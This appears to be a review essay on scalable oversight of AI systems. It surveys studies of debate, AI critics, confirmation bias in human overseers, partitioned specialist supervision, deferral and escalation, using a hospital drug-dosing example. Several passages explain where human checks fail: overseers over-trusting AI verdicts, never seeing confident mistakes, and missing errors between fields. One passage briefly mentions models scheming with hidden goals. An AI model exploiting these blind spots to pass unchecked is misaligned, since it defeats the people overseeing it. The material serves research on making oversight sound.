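Copies of one model are also a poor substitute for a group of people. Combining the votes of three people who had read the same debate raised accuracy from 43% to 62.5%. Doing the same with three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 raised it from 51% to 54%, which was not a significant increase.

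Researchers would have concluded that debate doesn't help non-experts if they had tested it only on Claude Sonnet 4, and that it does if they had used only Gemini 2.5 Pro with assigned beliefs. They couldn't have known which model resembled people without testing people too. Weak models are still useful for discarding bad ideas cheaply and for finding faults in a procedure. Before using one as a stand-in for people, researchers should give the same debates to a sample of people and check that the model changes its answers on the same questions and in the same direction as they do.

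The problem disappears if the weak model is the actual overseer, for example when a developer uses it to score a stronger model's answers during training. The model then only needs to judge well, and doesn't have to behave like a person.

### When the judge can check the objection

Elasky and colleagues found that debate can help weak models a good deal in judging a stronger model's solutions. A strong model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or an abstract puzzle in which the solver has to infer a rule from coloured grids. Another copy of that model, the critic, said whether it agreed with the solution and why. A weaker model then decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

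The researchers measured the judges' performance by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't score well by approving every solution.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points (+7.3 with simpler instructions) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points |
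| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points, not significant |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points, not significant |

In the three successful pairs, the critic told right solutions from wrong ones better than the unaided judge did, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge checked less when it had a critic. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict, it had done its own checking in 67 to 82% of cases without a critic but in only 16 to 31% with one. It tended to summarise the critic's objection rather than test it. Elasky and colleagues studied only five pairs, so they can't say whether these two conditions themselves contribute to success or just accompany more capable models.

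The tasks explain much of the difference from the study by Carro and colleagues. A critic of a program can name an input that makes it fail, and the judge can work through the code with that input. A critic of a puzzle solution can point to a square that breaks the rule. In both cases, the judge has everything it needs to test the objection. In a debate about American aviation policy, the judge can't verify what happened in 1973 from the debate itself, so it has to rely on memory or on which side sounds more credible.

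The debaters' roles also differed. Carro and colleagues always assigned one debater to defend the false statement, while Elasky's critics could agree with the proposer. The fact that a critic objected is evidence by itself only if the critic was free to agree.

In the study by Elasky and colleagues, the judge got all the benefit from a single critique, and further rebuttals didn't measurably improve or worsen its verdicts. This casts some doubt on the idea that debate works by breaking a dispute into ever smaller steps. But one well-chosen counterexample may already be the smallest step in a programming problem, and longer arguments may need more rounds. Elasky and colleagues hope that critics could also turn vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment is well designed, into small claims that a judge can evaluate, but they haven't tested this.

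A critic would be useful to the general physician if he could verify its objection. He can check "The creatinine cut-off on the FDA label is 1.5" by reading the label, but he would have to take somebody's word for "Her creatinine isn't really raised."

### Confirmation bias in oversight

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. An overseer of a good AI system already believes the system is right, since it usually is. *Confirmation bias* tested how well people could oversee a model they knew to be "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

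In its first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They answered alone, talked to a GPT-3.5 model for as long as they wished, and answered again. The researchers gave them tips from Bowman's participants, such as asking for specific facts before asking for the answer. The model had previously answered three of each person's questions correctly and one incorrectly. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both options.

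In the second experiment, people had more time and could use outside sources. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that might help them check its answer. A separate group of ten did the research without AI help.

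| Group | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Experiment 1, conversation only | 69% |
| Experiment 1, arguments for both options first | 73% |
| Experiment 2, AI answer | 74% |
| Experiment 2, AI answer and suggested questions | 73% |
| Experiment 2, no AI | 73% |
| Always following the AI, either experiment | 75% |

No group did better than it would have by simply accepting the model's answers. In the first experiment, people's overall accuracy improved from 55% to 71% but was still significantly worse than the model's alone. They reached the right answer in only 72 of the 192 cases that the model first got wrong. In 20 of those 72, the model changed its answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people noticed contradictions in its replies or pieced together the answer from several of them. These methods might not work on a model that makes consistent mistakes.

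People who had read arguments for both options moved less towards the model's answer and were more accurate when that answer was wrong. The researchers hadn't planned to compare accuracy on the wrong answers alone, and overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, partly because the model was wrong only a quarter of the time. A hospital that cares more about catching wrong doses than about avoiding delays to right ones might still prefer this method.

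In the second experiment, online research made people more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. This happened even among people offered an extra $15 for each correct answer. The researchers suggest that people became more confident in the whole answer whenever they found support for any part of it. The sentence about the 83-year-old woman could mislead a physician in the same way. He might look up apixaban, confirm that being over 80 counts towards the lower dose, and feel that he has checked the recommendation.

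The suggested questions didn't help, and in the first wave of participants they made performance slightly worse. Specialists thought only about 40% of the questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Deciding what to look up takes domain knowledge too, and these questions came from the model whose answer was in doubt.

Confirmation bias is a plausible explanation for these results, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, so an unbiased person might also become more confident after verifying a few of them. The fairest comparison is with the ten people who never saw the AI's answers. They did about as well on average, but their scores varied much more. Two of them got 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, and two got 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that the AI's answers lowered good researchers'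 scores and raised poor researchers' scores, but a larger trial could easily test this.

It may also help for people to attempt a problem before seeing the AI's answer. Bowman and colleagues cite research by Bansal and colleagues in which people and AI systems did worse together when people saw the AI's answer and reasons first. The hospital could ask the general physician to enter a dose before the system shows its own. If the doses differ, he could read the case for each and refer the prescription to the cardiologist if he can't verify the point on which they disagree. This check would still miss every prescription on which he and the system make the same mistake, as they might with an 83-year-old woman whose creatinine looks a little high.

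## Dividing a judgement among specialists

The general physician can refer a doubtful apixaban dose to the cardiologist because the question falls within cardiology. But an AI system's answer may draw on several fields, and no overseer has chunks for all of them.

Expertise can be narrow even within one field. Chess players specialise in particular openings, and *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving in expert chess players* (2009) tested them on positions from their own openings and from others. With their own openings, they performed about as well as players one standard deviation stronger. They also looked further ahead along fewer lines of play. *No level up!* reviews similar research in medicine, political science and the design of experiments. Experts who couldn't use their specialist knowledge relied on general rules of thumb and lost some of their advantage.

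Overseers may therefore have to divide a judgement among themselves. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Ren Yin, Takashi Ishida and Masashi Sugiyama propose a way to do this when each specialist can judge only whether the answer lies in their own field.

### Estimating accuracy from exclusions

Suppose the 83-year-old woman faints, and an AI system has to choose between four causes: an abnormal heart rhythm, a seizure, internal bleeding and low blood sugar. The cardiologist may not know why the woman fainted, but can rule out the heart rhythm. That leaves the patient's diagnosis largely unknown, but we can work out how often the system is right by collecting many such exclusions from many patients.

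1. The hospital collects questions with $K$ options each and puts one specialist in charge of each option.
2. For each question, it picks one of the specialists at random and asks whether their option is the answer.
3. If the specialist says yes, the hospital has the full answer. If the specialist says no, it records an exclusion.
4. It counts how often the system chose the excluded option.

Let $A$ be the system's accuracy, and let $q$ be the share of exclusions in which the system had chosen the excluded option. When the system is right, it can't have chosen that option. When it is wrong, it has chosen one of the $K-1$ wrong options, and the excluded option is equally likely to be any of them, so the two match with probability $1/(K-1)$. Therefore

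$$q = \frac{1-A}{K-1}, \qquad A = 1-(K-1)\,q$$

If there are four options and the system chose the excluded one 5% of the time, its accuracy is $1 - 3 \times 0.05$, or 85%. It is below 95% because two thirds of the system's mistakes fall on options that nobody excluded. Yin and colleagues write the same formula as $A = (K-1)\hat q-(K-2)$, where $\hat q = 1-q$ is the share of exclusions that the system avoided.

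Exclusions carry less information than full answers. The variance of the estimate is $A(1-A)/n$ with $n$ full answers and $(A+K-2)(1-A)/n$ with $n$ exclusions. To get the same precision, the hospital needs more exclusions than full answers by a factor of

$$1+\frac{K-2}{A} = 1+\frac{2}{0.85} \approx 3.4$$

Some specialists will say yes, which gives a full answer. With four options, 1,000 questions should produce about 250 full answers and 750 exclusions, which together are worth about 470 full answers.

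A hospital that wants to test only one system could do better by always asking the specialist whose option the system chose. If the method's assumptions hold, a yes means the system is right and a no means it is wrong, so 1,000 replies would test it as well as 1,000 full answers. But the hospital can reuse random exclusions to test the next system, and they give the specialists no hint of what a system chose.

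### Tests with simulated specialists

Yin and colleagues tested the method on questions with known answers and generated the exclusions by computer. The table gives some of their estimates of models' accuracy, with the standard deviation of each.

| Questions | From full answers | From exclusions | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam | 92.9% ± 1.5 | 92.7% ± 2.7 | 91.9% ± 1.1 |
| Medical abstracts, by type of disease | 70.4% ± 1.0 | 68.8% ± 1.1 | 69.7% ± 0.7 |
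| Japanese financial reports, by industry | 21.7% ± 2.9 | 26.6% ± 5.9 | 22.6% ± 2.6 |

The exclusions column uses as many exclusions as full answers for the medical exam, and $K-1$ times as many for the other two rows. Combining both kinds of label gave the most precise estimate each time. The method works worst when there are many options and the model is usually wrong. The financial reports covered 16 industries, so at an accuracy of 20% it would take 71 exclusions to match one full answer. On a smaller set of 496 reports, the estimate from exclusions was 10.8% with a standard deviation of 16.5 points, too imprecise to be useful.

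Yin and colleagues also used exclusions to guide a search for better AI workflows, meaning ways of combining several calls to a language model. The resulting workflows beat hand-designed ones on science, maths and medical questions. They scored candidates both by the raw share of exclusions avoided and by the corrected accuracy, then reported whichever version did better, which somewhat favours their method.

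Real specialists may be less reliable than simulated ones. *Medical errors as a result of specialization* (2003) gave four cases each to 32 physicians from four subspecialties of internal medicine. The physicians tended to "pull" cases towards their own specialty, by thinking of more diagnoses within it and rating them as more probable. If specialists wrongly claimed 10% of the cases that belong to someone else, then with four options, 23% of the supposedly full answers would be wrong, and a system with 85% accuracy would appear to score about 67% on them.

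The option to ask about also has to be chosen at random. If specialists could pick an option to exclude, they might pick the most obviously wrong one. The system would rarely have chosen it either, so its accuracy would look too high. Yin and colleagues avoid this by having a computer choose. They acknowledge that experts' fields may overlap and that open-ended questions may not fit a multiple-choice format. The woman might also have fainted for two reasons at once, or for one that isn't on the list.

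### One number for capability

Partitioned supervision treats specialists as knowing different things. Other work on oversight describes each party by one number. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, give each of two AI consultants a capability $\kappa_1$ or $\kappa_2$ and the judge a capability $\kappa_J$. They assume that average accuracy increases with capability and that at least one consultant is more capable than the judge:

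$$\text{Acc}_i = f(\kappa_i), \qquad \text{Acc}_J = f(\kappa_J), \qquad \kappa_J < \max(\kappa_1,\kappa_2)$$

Their method is an alternative to debate in which the consultants try to agree instead of trying to win.

1. Each consultant answers the question independently.
2. Each reads the other's argument and looks for the crux, which is the premise or step on which they disagree.
3. Each updates its confidence and either keeps its answer or adopts the other's.
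4. They repeat this until they agree or have taken five turns.
5. The judge reads the discussion and gives a final answer.

The researchers tested two pairs of models on a total of 620 expert-level questions that only one model in the pair had initially answered correctly. Two weaker models acted as judges. They were right 19.6% of the time unaided, 49.2% after a debate, 57.0% after reading separate arguments from the two consultants, and 62.1% after disagreement resolution. A stronger judge, GPT-4, did slightly better with debate.

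However, when the researchers analysed one of the judges, they found that it had accepted the consultants' agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases, so it would almost always accept a wrong answer that both had settled on. Always taking the stronger consultant's first answer would have been right 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than the whole procedure. The discussion did add something, because the judges still averaged about 59% accuracy when the researchers rebalanced the questions so that each consultant started out right about half the time. But the test left out every question on which both consultants began with the same wrong answer, and Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants are honest.

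The consultant with the lower average was right in 35% of the disagreements. A made-up example with two doctors shows that an average can't identify those cases.

| Chance of a right answer | Heart rhythm question | Kidney question | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiologist | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Kidney specialist | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

A single number for each doctor can't determine how well they do on every question, because the cardiologist's number would have to be higher than the kidney specialist's for the first question and lower for the second. Jiang and colleagues avoid this contradiction by defining capability as average accuracy over a set of questions, but the two doctors score the same on that measure. A hospital would get 75% of the questions right if it assigned them at random, and 90% if it matched them to the doctors' fields. The averages also depend on the mix of questions.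 If 80% were about heart rhythm, the cardiologist would average 84% and the kidney specialist 66%.

The same problem affects the comparison between judge and consultant. An AI system might outperform the cardiologist on medical questions overall and still be worse at apixaban doses. Jiang and colleagues prove that discussions between consultants can lower the accuracy of a judge who is at least as capable as they are, so the cardiologist could become less accurate by deferring to the system on the questions she knows best. A separate score for each field would avoid this, but ten specialists and twenty fields would require 200 scores, each based on enough test cases to be reliable.

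### Specialists who disagree

Sending a question to specialists in the right field doesn't settle it if they disagree. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, point out that current methods of scalable oversight assume that one person can give a clear and correct verdict on each part of a divided task. They expect some parts to still require difficult judgements. For example, a reviewer might have to decide how much an experiment on one model reveals about whether a more advanced one is scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). They think dividing a task still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they don't know how often that is true of AI alignment research.

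Experts seem to agree more on narrow questions. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), specialists reviewed papers on whether microbes cause cancer. They disagreed completely in 7.7% of cases on specific multiple-choice items and in 19.8% on questions that asked for a rating on a scale, such as the overall strength of the case against a microbe. The comparison is rough because the question formats differ.

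Agreement also varies greatly between subjects. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) had three experts rate AI responses about mental health. Only about 27% of the variation in a single expert's ratings reflected real differences between the responses, and the rest came from disagreement and measurement error. The experts disagreed most about the items with the highest stakes. By contrast, *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026) found high agreement among five experts, with reliability scores from 0.75 to 0.94. Those scores are for the average of all five experts' ratings, which is more reliable than one expert's rating. The equivalent scores for a single expert are about 0.37 to 0.76, still higher than the 0.27 in the mental health study.

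Averaging several verdicts works well against random mistakes, but it doesn't help much with the mental health ratings, because the experts disagreed systematically. They had different clinical frameworks and different views of what an AI system should do at all. Two cardiologists could likewise agree on every fact about a frail woman who keeps falling and still disagree about whether she should take a drug that makes bleeding worse. Whoever makes the final decision needs to know that they disagree and why, which an average would hide.

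### Errors where fields meet

Specialists can each make a correct judgement and still produce a wrong decision together. Suppose a dermatologist prescribes itraconazole for the 83-year-old woman's fungal infection while the cardiologist keeps her on 5 mg of apixaban. Each prescription is right by itself, but her apixaban dose should be halved when she takes both drugs. A specialist who sees only one of the prescriptions can't notice the error.

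*Cognition errors in the treatment course of patients with anastomotic failure after colorectal resection* reports the case of a patient whose doctors used a scan to measure an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in the body's main artery, and then repaired it. Part of the patient's colon later lost its blood supply, and when surgeons removed that part they found cancer. The tumour had been visible on the original scan, but the team was looking at the aneurysm and missed it. Had they noticed it, they could have operated on the colon first, while its blood supply was intact. A tumour is easier to see on a scan when you already know it is there, so the case doesn't show that a generalist would have found it.

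The number of places to look grows faster than the number of fields. An argument that draws on $m$ fields has $m(m-1)/2$ pairs of fields, or 66 for the 12 fields that Zador estimated for the Riemann proof. In *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*, Mai, Kaczér and colleagues hypothesize that if the solutions to the parts of a task are aligned with human values, the complete solution will be too, which they call "part-to-complete generalization". Their proposal relies on this hypothesis, and they call for researchers to measure how well it holds.

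Whoever combines the specialists' verdicts also needs to know whether their errors are independent. Suppose three specialists check the same claim and each misses an error 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it 0.8% of the time. If all three rely on one AI-written summary that leaves out the itraconazole, that could rise to 20%. Bowkis and colleagues consider this a serious gap in current oversight methods. They imagine ten papers that each suggest a new AI agent is safe but share one unproven assumption about how such agents work. A reviewer who counted them as ten independent pieces of evidence would be far too confident.

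The general physician may be better than any of the specialists at combining their verdicts. He doesn't know the creatinine cut-off, but he sees the woman's whole list of drugs and can ask whether anyone has considered them together. *Getting a balance between generalisation and specialisation in mental health services* makes a similar case for generalists in psychiatry, though it explicitly defends general services and so isn't neutral. It argues that generalists are versatile when a diagnosis is uncertain or a patient has several, and that handovers between specialist teams are often inefficient. A commentary summarised by AHRQ PSNet, a US patient safety website, suggests that specialists are more likely than generalists to fix on an early diagnosis in complex cases, and recommends consulting across disciplines.

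### Whom to ask

In machine learning, the problem of when to hand a case to an expert is called learning to defer. With several experts, the ideal rule is for the system to find the expert most likely to be right about the case, and defer if that expert is at least as likely to be right as the system itself.

Learning this rule from data is harder. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, trained an image classifier that could defer to simulated dog experts, each with 85% accuracy on five breeds. The system became less accurate as experts were added, which should never happen in an ideal system. The standard training method treats "ask expert 1", "ask expert 2" and so on as extra answers that compete with the ordinary ones. If the classifier's two leading answers have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, adding one expert with 80% accuracy shrinks the gap between them from 0.80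 to 0.44, and adding ten shrinks it to 0.09. The smaller gap makes it harder for the classifier to learn which answer is right. Liu and colleagues largely solved this by crediting, for each training example, only the highest-rated expert among those who were right.

A hospital can avoid much of this difficulty by starting from a directory of its staff's fields. It still needs to monitor each specialist's workload, because *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) notes that real systems often send most cases to a few experts. The hospital also doesn't learn how well the other specialists would have judged those cases, so it could occasionally send the same case to two people and compare their verdicts.

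### When to escalate

*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) states the basic condition for consulting an expert: the expected reduction in loss should exceed the fee. If the physician is wrong with probability $e_0$ and the specialist with probability $e_1$, a mistake costs $L$ and a consultation costs $c$, he should escalate when

$$(e_0-e_1)\,L > c$$

If the physician gets 10% of such doses wrong and the cardiologist 2%, calling the cardiologist is worthwhile when the harm from a wrong dose is more than 12.5 times the burden of the call. The error rates have to be for this kind of case, since the physician's average over all prescriptions may hide the ones he handles badly.

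An AI system's confidence can also trigger escalation. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025), an AI system and paid online raters checked the factual accuracy of 1,918 AI-written sentences. The AI checked each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of usable results that agreed with the majority.

| Who judged | Accuracy |
|---|---|
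| People alone, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people judging the 280 least certain sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

On the 280 uncertain sentences, unaided people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Showing people the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence made them rely on the AI too much, while showing only search results and quotations did not. As people got more practice, this evidence stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of help made them less accurate.

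Jain and colleagues picked a confidence threshold that worked well on these same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones. The bigger weakness is that people never see the AI's confident mistakes. By the reported figures, about 125 of the AI's roughly 236 mistakes were in sentences it was confident about. A hospital should therefore also escalate a random sample of confident recommendations, along with cases that are risky for reasons the system may not recognise, such as a patient with prescriptions from two departments.

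### What to record about the reader

A note that "a doctor approved this" doesn't show which mistakes the doctor could have caught. A more useful record for the apixaban prescription might look like this.

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Field and subfield | Cardiology, mainly atrial fibrillation |
| Question the reader answered | Does the dose follow the label's three criteria? |
| What the reader did not judge | Interactions with other drugs |
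| What the reader saw, and when | Age, weight and creatinine; the system's dose only after entering her own |
| Relevant approach or school of thought | Prefers full doses even for patients who fall |
| Recent result on planted errors | Caught 17 of 20 |
| Date and version of the system | 5 December 2026, version 4 |

The date of a test matters because people's skills and the systems they review both change. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) presents a routing method for experts whose availability varies and whose reliability may change over time. A cardiologist who caught 17 of 20 planted errors two years ago may do better or worse today.

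If the hospital later discovers that the system ignores itraconazole, it can search these records for every prescription that someone approved without checking for interactions, and review those patients first.
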